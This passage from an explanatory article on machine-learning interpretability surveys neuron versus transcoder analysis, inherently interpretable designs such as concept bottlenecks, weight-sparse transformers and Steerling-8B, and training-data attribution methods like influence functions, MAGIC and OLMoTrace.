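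They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, a number similar to the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer the transcoders were imitating. At most sizes, more than half of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. The other features often stayed close to their random starting directions, which suggests that many of them reflect the transcoder more than the model.

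They also kept only the few dozen strongest neuron activations at each token and trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output. This preserved the original model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures.

Neurons did badly at representing specific two-word phrases. Transcoders had a feature that really responded to the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while neurons did in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent. The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but over a wider range of activations the neurons were clearly more mixed. All of these measurements were automated, and people did not systematically check them.

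Other results are less favourable to Cammarata. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions of a neuron into single conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this system found about five meanings per neuron. It counts a neuron's responses to causation and to prepositions as separate meanings, for instance, and Cammarata might call some of the groups offshoots of one job. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used an AI system to describe 100 neurons and then tell active examples from inactive ones using the descriptions. The descriptions scored about 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary network and 0.866 for those in a network designed to have few active neurons, where guessing would score 0.5. The AI system was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, so better tools might close part of the gap.

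Modern language models may also have cleaner neurons than older ones because they use gated neurons such as SwiGLU. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on artificial clusters of data, neurons specialised in particular clusters, and networks with gated neurons needed fewer examples to learn than those with ReLU neurons.

None of these papers repeats the audit of Qwen3-32B or the retraining of InceptionV1.

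### The dispute over one main job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. An obvious candidate is the pairing of "Iy" and "do it yourself", which most people wouldn't call one thing.

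Cammarata answers that the number of meanings a neuron has matters less than why they share it. Researchers can still study a network when a neuron has three related meanings, because they can describe all three. This is a reasonable defence of working with neurons, but it makes the 90 percent figure somewhat less exciting. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who admires the work, also points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. He quotes an observer who said that people outside interpretability were ecstatic, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine.

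Nanda also worries that someone who knows some of what a neuron does may not know everything it does, Hindustan Times reports, and that a harmless neuron could be part of something dangerous in combination with others. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that detects pointed objects contributes to a plan for world domination when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and perfect labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal this.

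Cammarata replies that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network might be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that such a map might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this highly speculative. Nobody has yet mapped a large language model this way, so his reply mainly proposes a plan rather than refuting the objection.

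Goodfire sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it benefits if people believe that networks are easy to understand. That is a reason to want outside replications. But the company has also backed alternatives to neurons, so this incentive gives little reason to suspect a bias towards neurons in particular. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented a public interface built on autoencoder features, though Goodfire retired the interface in February 2026.

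### Results that would decide between the two views

Neither polysemantic neurons nor interpretable autoencoder features prove that a network uses superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, and adds that autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks without superposition.

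A second circuit like the one Cammarata and Olah thought they had found in 2019 would be much better evidence. It would need a concept that the network stores across neurons with unrelated functions, and later neurons that respond to the combination. Shabalin and Piotrowski have a candidate. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none of them is dedicated to red. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons do isolate the colour, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents these features. Researchers still need to show that the model itself uses the mixture. They could change the neurons' activations together along the "red" combination, then change them by the same total amount in other combinations, and see whether later neurons and the translation respond specifically to the first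 change.

Training the same network repeatedly would test whether superposition or recursive generalisation explains which features share a neuron. If superposition packs features together because they rarely occur together, there should be many almost equally good ways to group them, and networks trained from different random starts should often put different features in the same neuron. If neurons grow by recursive generalisation, the same kinds of neighbouring features should share a neuron across runs. InceptionV1 is small enough for researchers to train many times, and people could judge the groupings without knowing which run or architecture each neuron came from.

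## Building networks that can be read from the start

All the methods described so far try to make sense of a network that nobody designed to be legible. Some researchers prefer to make legibility a requirement of the design. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 also became easier to read, but as a side effect of ordinary engineering changes.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for building readable models from the start is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people often use a model too complicated to understand, then fit a second, simpler model to its predictions and call that the explanation. Rudin argues that the second model is either redundant or untrustworthy. If it always matched what the original computes, people could use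 it instead. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a judge can't tell which ones.

Even a model that matches another's predictions perfectly may use different information to make them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history, so the journalists' model could have matched its predictions without describing how it works.

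Both sides of her dilemma have exceptions. An explanation that makes the original model redundant can still be worth having, because people may only be able to find it by training the opaque model first. Nobody would have guessed the Fourier method for clock addition without taking apart a network that had learned it. An imperfect explanation is also useful when people know where it fails. Engineers use approximations this way. But explanations of black boxes rarely come with a statement of where they fail, so her warning applies to most of the ones people use.

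She also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake, and a judge who sees only the final score is unlikely to notice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case against black boxes and cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

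### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Ella Scallan (2026), Rudin traces her view to a project on New York City's power grid. The data included barely comprehensible repair tickets and cable records from the 1880s. A black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the models and the data. After those corrections, the simple models were more accurate than the black boxes had been. On the same version of the data, the algorithms had differed by at most 1 percent.

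Her theoretical explanation uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the set contains every f with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Noisy data make this set large. Suppose a model predicts reoffending correctly for 70 percent of 1,000 people. The margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points, so the data will often fail to distinguish it from a model that is right 69 percent of the time. When a great many models are practically tied, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin says that she and her collaborators have proved that under very general conditions simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

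Rashomon sets also complicate explanations of a single model. A variable can be crucial to one model in the set and irrelevant to another that predicts equally well. An importance score from one model therefore describes only that model. To learn whether the variable matters for predicting reoffending, one has to look across the whole set.

### From tables to photographs

The argument works best for tables, where each column already means something to people, such as age or the number of past arrests. In a photograph, the equivalent of a column is the brightness of one pixel. Three rules about pixels could not identify a bird, and nobody would learn anything from reading them.

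Noise also gives less reason to expect simple models to do well here. People mostly agree about what a photograph shows, so the labels are fairly reliable. Language models learn from trillions of words, which can support a far more complex model than a few thousand court records can. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She has never needed a black box in her work, but that work is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so it is little evidence about whether a short set of rules could translate a sentence.

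One approach is to make only the network's first step readable and leave the rest as opaque as before. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) multiply the inputs X by a learned matrix B before passing them to an ordinary network g, so the prediction is g(BX). Penalties during training push whole rows and columns of B to zero. If a column is zero, the model ignores the corresponding input. Each remaining row gives the weights for a sum that people can read. For example, if the only row left is (1, 1, 0), g receives only the sum of the first two inputs.

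### Recognising a bird by its parts

A concept bottleneck makes a network's last step understandable. The model first scores concepts that people can name, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the design as giving each concept its own neuron and requiring training data with labels for both the concepts and the answers.

Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for "red plumage", 0.8 for "crest" and 0.1 for "long bill". If the weights for "cardinal" are 2, 1 and −1, the cardinal's total is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.5. Someone who sees that the bird has no crest can set that score to zero, which lowers the total to 1.7 and may change the answer.

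However, the scores can contain information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species have equally red plumage, but the network scores one 0.95 for "red plumage" and the other 0.85. The last step can use this difference to distinguish the species, even though it has nothing to do with redness.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested an existing method on photographs of 200 bird species after replacing its concepts with random words. It still came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. This happened because the method had assigned each concept to certain species and labelled it only in photographs of those species. If "banana" is marked present only in photographs of cardinals, a network that learns "banana" has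 learned to recognise cardinals.

Leakage can also arise because each concept score is a weighted sum of the underlying network's activations. If there are as many independent scores as activations, the last step can recover the original activations from the scores and use those, whatever the concepts are named. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many scores as activations were enough to preserve accuracy.

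### Taking the concepts from the network itself

People usually choose the concepts in advance or ask a language model for a list. For skin lesions, such lists included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task.

The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that almost never activate. For each remaining feature, GPT-4.1 looks at ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and suggests a name. It then labels about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present. The researchers train a new concept layer on those labels, with a linear classifier on top. They don't use the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck, because a name is only a guess about what a feature does.

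To limit leakage, they restrict the number of concepts behind each decision. They measure a concept's contribution as the size of its score times its weight, then count how many concepts it takes to cover 95 percent of the total. With three to five concepts per decision, the real concepts gave better accuracy than random words, but with ten or more the two were about equal, which suggests that the concept names no longer meant much.

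In one of their examples, the model wrongly diagnosed a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis, so a doctor could have seen which observation to dispute. But the explanation doesn't show why the model detected the nests, because the network that scores the concepts is still a black box. It could be responding to a spurious cue, and De Santis and colleagues say there is no systematic way to check.

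A fixed list of concepts can also leave out something important. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that keeps the autoencoder features that are easy to interpret and control, and adds concepts chosen by people.

### Layers that are steps of a known method

Designers can also derive each layer from a calculation they already understand. This is algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding. It starts from an optimisation method that repeats one step many times, and lays out the repetitions as layers, so that the fifth layer performs the fifth step. (The name refers to turning a known method into a network, which is roughly the opposite of unfolding a trained network into parts.)

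The standard example is sparse coding, the problem that a sparse autoencoder's encoder learns to solve approximately. Given activations x and a fixed list of directions D, the task is to find a list of strengths z, mostly zero, that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the total size of the strengths. A classic method starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The difference x − Dz is the part of the activations that the current strengths don't yet explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each direction matches that remainder, and η sets the size of the step. The soft threshold S then moves every number towards zero by ηλ, and any number smaller than that becomes zero:

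S(v) = sign(v) × max(|v| − ηλ, 0)

If strengths can't be negative, S(v) becomes max(0, v − ηλ), which is a ReLU with a bias of −ηλ. Expanding the bracket gives S(ηDᵀx + (I − ηDᵀD)z), where I is the identity matrix. Like a neural network layer, this multiplies by matrices, adds the results and applies a threshold.

In the earlier example, three features are stored in two neurons as arrows at 120 degrees. When features 1 and 2 are both present, a single reading gives each half its true strength. With non-negative strengths, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the update gives both 0.20 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.46 after three, eventually approaching 0.80. Feature 3 stays at zero throughout. The penalty causes the remaining shortfall, and with λ = 0.01 the strengths approach 0.98. So several simple layers can undo interference that one layer cannot, and we can say exactly what each layer contributes.

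In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained the matrices and thresholds on examples instead of calculating them from D, and got good answers in far fewer steps. Training weakens the interpretation somewhat, because each layer still has the form of an optimisation step but its matrices no longer have to equal the ones in the formula.

Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in 2023. In their "white-box" transformer, CRATE, every layer is meant to make the representation of the tokens more compact and sparser. The attention part approximates a step that compresses the tokens towards a few learned subspaces, and a soft-threshold step like the one above replaces the MLP. The designers therefore know what each layer is supposed to do, but researchers still have to discover what each learned direction means, such as whether it stands for wings or for water. Because the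 network is trained to improve its final prediction, they also have to measure whether the layers actually perform the derived steps.

### Removing almost all the connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers keep an ordinary design but restrict the weights so that each neuron has only a few connections, rather than the thousands it would have in a normal network. This makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

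Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The updates still covered every weight, so a removed connection could come back if it proved useful. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

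They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right continuation a probability of roughly 86 percent on average, with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact made the model much worse at the task.

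The clearest circuit predicts the quote mark that closes a Python string, which must match the one that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at either kind of quote, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then predicts a double quote if that value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

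The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the 32 outside the circuit presumably matter for other text. Only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising failure of the complete model is much better evidence for the explanation than finding a small circuit.

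The circuits are more doubtful. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. Searching for the smallest set of parts that works when everything else is frozen risks this mismatch, since those parts may solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. The six pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues first found for "The princess lost her" had the same problem. Gao and colleagues agree that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test.

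A circuit also covers only one task, while a weight can do different things in different texts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore looks for explanations of single weights. It reports finding them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models, because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices and gain little from zeros scattered at random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either training for interpretability more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits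 from existing models.

In a first attempt at extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training encouraged the two models to work in combination, with one processing the text up to some layer and the other running the remaining layers.

The researchers then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and two successful edits can't show that the dense model works like the sparse one throughout.

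Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs, much like one of the pieces in parameter decomposition but with far fewer connections. They choose A and B to minimise the difference between W's outputs and AB's on a small sample of real activations.

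At equal accuracy, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders or a variant of VPD, and the method used less than 1 percent as much data. It worked on one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small after the researchers fine-tuned the nonzero values. Replacing one matrix at a time keeps errors from accumulating, so the result for the larger model is weaker evidence than the model's size suggests. A unit with few connections also may not stand for anything people can name.

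### A language model with named concepts

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter model that it called the first inherently interpretable language model. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B has a concept bottleneck between the transformer and the final scores for each word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company first built a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens with them. The bottleneck expresses the transformer's last hidden state as a sum of known concepts, "unknown" concepts that the model learned on its own, and a residual. Each word's score is a weighted sum of this state, so it splits exactly into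 a contribution from each part. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. The concept module contains 4 percent of the parameters, and the sum doesn't show how the layers below it determined that a concept was present. Some of the prediction also goes through parts that nobody named in advance. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) gives examples of what the unknown concepts turned out to mean, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages.

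A LessWrong discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection seems too strong as stated, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score. Leakage is the more serious worry. A direction labeled "medicine" can affect the output and still carry information unrelated to medicine, as the random words did for birds.

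The objection rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and the favourable measurements come from Guide Labs. Its published package can run the model but doesn't include the training code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the training. They could still test whether changing a concept alters only what its name implies.

### The price in accuracy and compute

The approaches are measured against different baselines, so their trade-offs are not directly comparable. In the concept bottleneck row, the second figure for each dataset is an average over settings that allow 5 to 30 concepts per decision.

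| Route | Compared with | Measured price |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | COMPAS | No loss of accuracy |
| Concept bottleneck from the network's own features | The original network | With 5 concepts and on average: birds 3.0 and 2.5 points, skin lesions 6.6 and 3.9, ImageNet 4.0 and 2.5 |
| White-box transformer | Vision transformers of similar size | Slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet in early versions |
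| Weight-sparse transformer | A dense model of equal ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, for both training and use |
| Steerling-8B | Open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times the compute | Average benchmark score within about 10 percent |

The losses De Santis and colleagues report are small for a concept bottleneck. With five concepts per decision, a method that uses concepts suggested by a language model lost 14 to 19 points on the same three datasets. Naming and labelling each concept with GPT-4.1 cost about 16 cents, or roughly $12 in total for skin lesions and $420 for ImageNet.

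Tan and colleagues report 30 percent less error on a dataset about Alzheimer's disease than with other networks that select their input variables. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy people would lose or gain by replacing an unrestricted network.

Comparing Steerling-8B with other companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in data and design. Guide Labs ran a cleaner test by training smaller models with and without the module. It found a small penalty that did not grow as it increased the compute by a factor of more than 1,000. This is encouraging if others can reproduce it.

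These bottlenecks add little compute partly because they leave much of the network uninterpreted. De Santis and colleagues keep the original image network unchanged, and Steerling-8B still has a full transformer beneath its concepts. Weight-sparse training simplifies the connections in every layer, but the compute it requires has so far limited it to very small models.

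## Tracing outputs back to training data

Even a fully readable network doesn't show how training produced it. In the two-neuron network for |x − y|, neuron B exists because of training pairs like (3, 5), but its weights contain no record of them. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works. She asks why it works that way, and argues that without knowing a model's origins, people don't "understand why anything works".

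Researchers trace a network's outputs back to its training data using training-data attribution, which scores individual examples by how much they influenced an output. They also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, to study how its mechanisms form.

### Retraining without an example

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, train the network again with everything else unchanged, and compare the outputs, usually the network's loss on some text. Measuring every example in a dataset of a million this way would take a million training runs.

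Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the influence of duplicated documents. If a document appears twice in the data, deleting either copy may change almost nothing, so both copies score near zero even if the network learned something important from them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy lowers the performance of practical attribution methods too.

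### A shortcut from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting training data without retraining the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from robust statistics to deep learning, where Koh and Liang introduced it in 2017.

Give every training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't. If Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i for a network with parameters θ, training looks for the θ that minimises the weighted total. At the minimum, the gradient of the total is zero:

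Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ(θ) = 0

If the weight of example j changes slightly, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to wⱼ gives

∇Lⱼ(θ) + H × dθ/dwⱼ = 0, so dθ/dwⱼ = −H⁻¹∇Lⱼ(θ)

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Deleting example j lowers its weight by 1, so the parameters should move by about H⁻¹∇Lⱼ(θ). Multiplying this by the gradient of the output φ gives the estimated change in the output:

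∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ(θ)

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the network has a single parameter θ, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each point x. Training gives the mean, θ = 3. The gradient for the point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Each point adds 1 to the second derivative of the total loss, so H = 3. The shortcut predicts that deleting 6 will move θ by −3/3 = −1, from 3 to 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5.

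The shortcut is wrong because H still includes the deleted point. Without that point, H would be 2, and the shortcut would give the exact change, −3/2.

| Deleted | True new mean | Shortcut's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 2.33 |

For single deletions, the shortcut ranks the effects correctly but underestimates each by a third. With 1,000 points, the shortfall would be 0.1 percent. The last row shows a different kind of error. Adding the separate predictions for 2 and 6 implies that deleting both leaves a higher mean than deleting 6 alone, when it actually leaves a lower one. The point 2 pulls the mean down while 6 is in the data and pulls it up once 6 is gone, so no single score for it can be right in both cases.

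### Why large networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the loss of a real network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Researchers can adjust H to make it invertible, but the formula then no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out.

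The Hessian is also too large to store, let alone invert, since a network with 125 million parameters has one with about 16 quadrillion entries. Retraining adds another problem because two runs on the same data produce different networks if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. If a network retrained without one example behaves differently, the missing example may not be the cause.

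The simplest approximation ignores H and treats a training example as influential if its gradient resembles the gradient of the output. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) compresses the gradients with random projections and combines results from several checkpoints. In the same year, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models for the first time. They used EK-FAC, which approximates H with products of much smaller matrices for each layer. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team inspected the most influential texts and found that the scores mostly reflected surface features rather than meaning, but that the similarities became more abstract in larger models, as a later study also found.

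### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative of a trained network's output with respect to each training example's weight, without inverting the Hessian. It starts from the output and goes backwards through the training updates, using the chain rule to calculate how the output depends on the parameters at each step and adding up the effect of each example's weight. The derivative is exact whether or not training reached a minimum.

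The calculation uses a method from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that handles models of up to 2 billion parameters. The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights don't make the derivative change erratically, so many standard training recipes have to be modified first.

In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random start and the order of the data, so they predict how one specific network would have turned out with different data. Earlier methods predicted the average over many possible networks. MAGIC still extends a straight line from the current data weights, so if 6 were removed from 1, 2 and 6, it would make the same wrong prediction of 2 for the mean, which would actually be 1.5.

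Other methods that follow the training run take more shortcuts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026) found that existing ones assumed plain gradient descent, although developers train almost all modern models with the AdamW optimiser. They corrected the formula and compared both versions with the true effect of removing an example from one update. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Each update adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, so estimates are worst for examples the network saw long before the end of training.

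### How the estimates compare with retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers delete random subsets of the data, often 1 percent at a time, retrain the network on the rest, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the output. A score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly, and guessing would score 0. A method that made every effect a third too small, like the shortcut for single deletions in the mean example, could still score 1.

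| Network and training | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small images | Earlier methods | 0.25 |
| ResNet-9, small images | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | TRAK and EK-FAC | No better than guessing |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| 92-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on stories | MAGIC, 500 passes for 500 outputs | 0.995 |
| 92-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on stories | SPELL, 100 passes for 500 outputs | 0.55 |
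| 152-million-parameter model, 100 steps of training | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86-million-parameter model, whole training run | MAGIC with clipping | 0.17 and 0.22 |

Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For ResNet-9, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a separate pass through training for every output, while the older methods do most of their computation only once, so MAGIC takes more computation than they do when there are thousands of outputs to explain.

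*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring weighted combinations of outputs. Differentiating a combination takes one pass through training, the same as differentiating a single output, and the separate scores can then be estimated from fewer passes. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses combinations that help predict the results of retraining. As the table shows, its score falls by almost half when it uses a fifth of the passes, but this is still better than the 0.41 from calculating exact scores for 100 of the outputs and using those to estimate the rest.

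*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model, AirRep, to represent texts in a way that helps estimate the influence of training data on a model's outputs. AirRep beat a leading gradient-based method on all four datasets tested. The researchers trained it on data from a model with half a billion parameters and also used it for models with up to 7 billion.

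*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last two rows of the table, tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. MAGIC's earlier successes with language models were all in fine-tuning, which is much shorter. In the 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a value that large, and almost 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Clipping the quantity kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining, although Lee and colleagues tested this with only 12 deletions in each of two runs.

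The scores were accurate over short stretches of training, but the ranking of individual blocks of text applied only to the run that produced it. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. So a high score doesn't mean a block would matter to another model trained on the same data.

Scores for whole types of text were more stable. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The models practised multiplying then adding, and the test asked them to add then multiply. To see which types of text the model depended on, Lee and colleagues deleted each type and continued training from a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared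 with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so some of their effect may come from teaching the model how to write its answers.

### Influential text and matching text

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions, an attribution method, can find the text where a model learned a fact. They deleted the relevant sentences from the training data and trained a second model without them. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both places, and also sentences that mentioned only one of them if its name was rare enough. For facts that the original model knew and the second model didn't, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the deleted sentences.

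For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both things, while 66 percent mentioned just one. When the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one, at most 26 percent of the top ten mentioned both. The methods did better on grammar, with up to 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars". Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself".

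The scores may still be right despite these results, because a sentence that states a fact may not be why the model knows it. Deleting the sentences only lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts with enough support in the data. The model could have inferred many of the answers from related facts, or guessed them because they are common.

The choice of which output to trace also matters, because the loss on a sentence depends on everything in it, including its style. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore traces a chosen behaviour back to the training data instead, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does the same for interpretable parts of a language model.

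Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models. It finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, but doesn't estimate the data's influence on the answer. To make the search fast, they sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

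In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found training documents containing those words. Deleting one of these documents would probably not change the output, because the others would remain. The model could also have learned the same fact from a page that says "Seattle opened its tower for the fair in 1962", but OLMoTrace would not match that page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

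Small edits can also hide a source from text matching. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code breaks long matches into short ones that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Matching still helps check whether a seemingly original phrase is a copy, which influence scores do not directly show.

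### Watching a mechanism form

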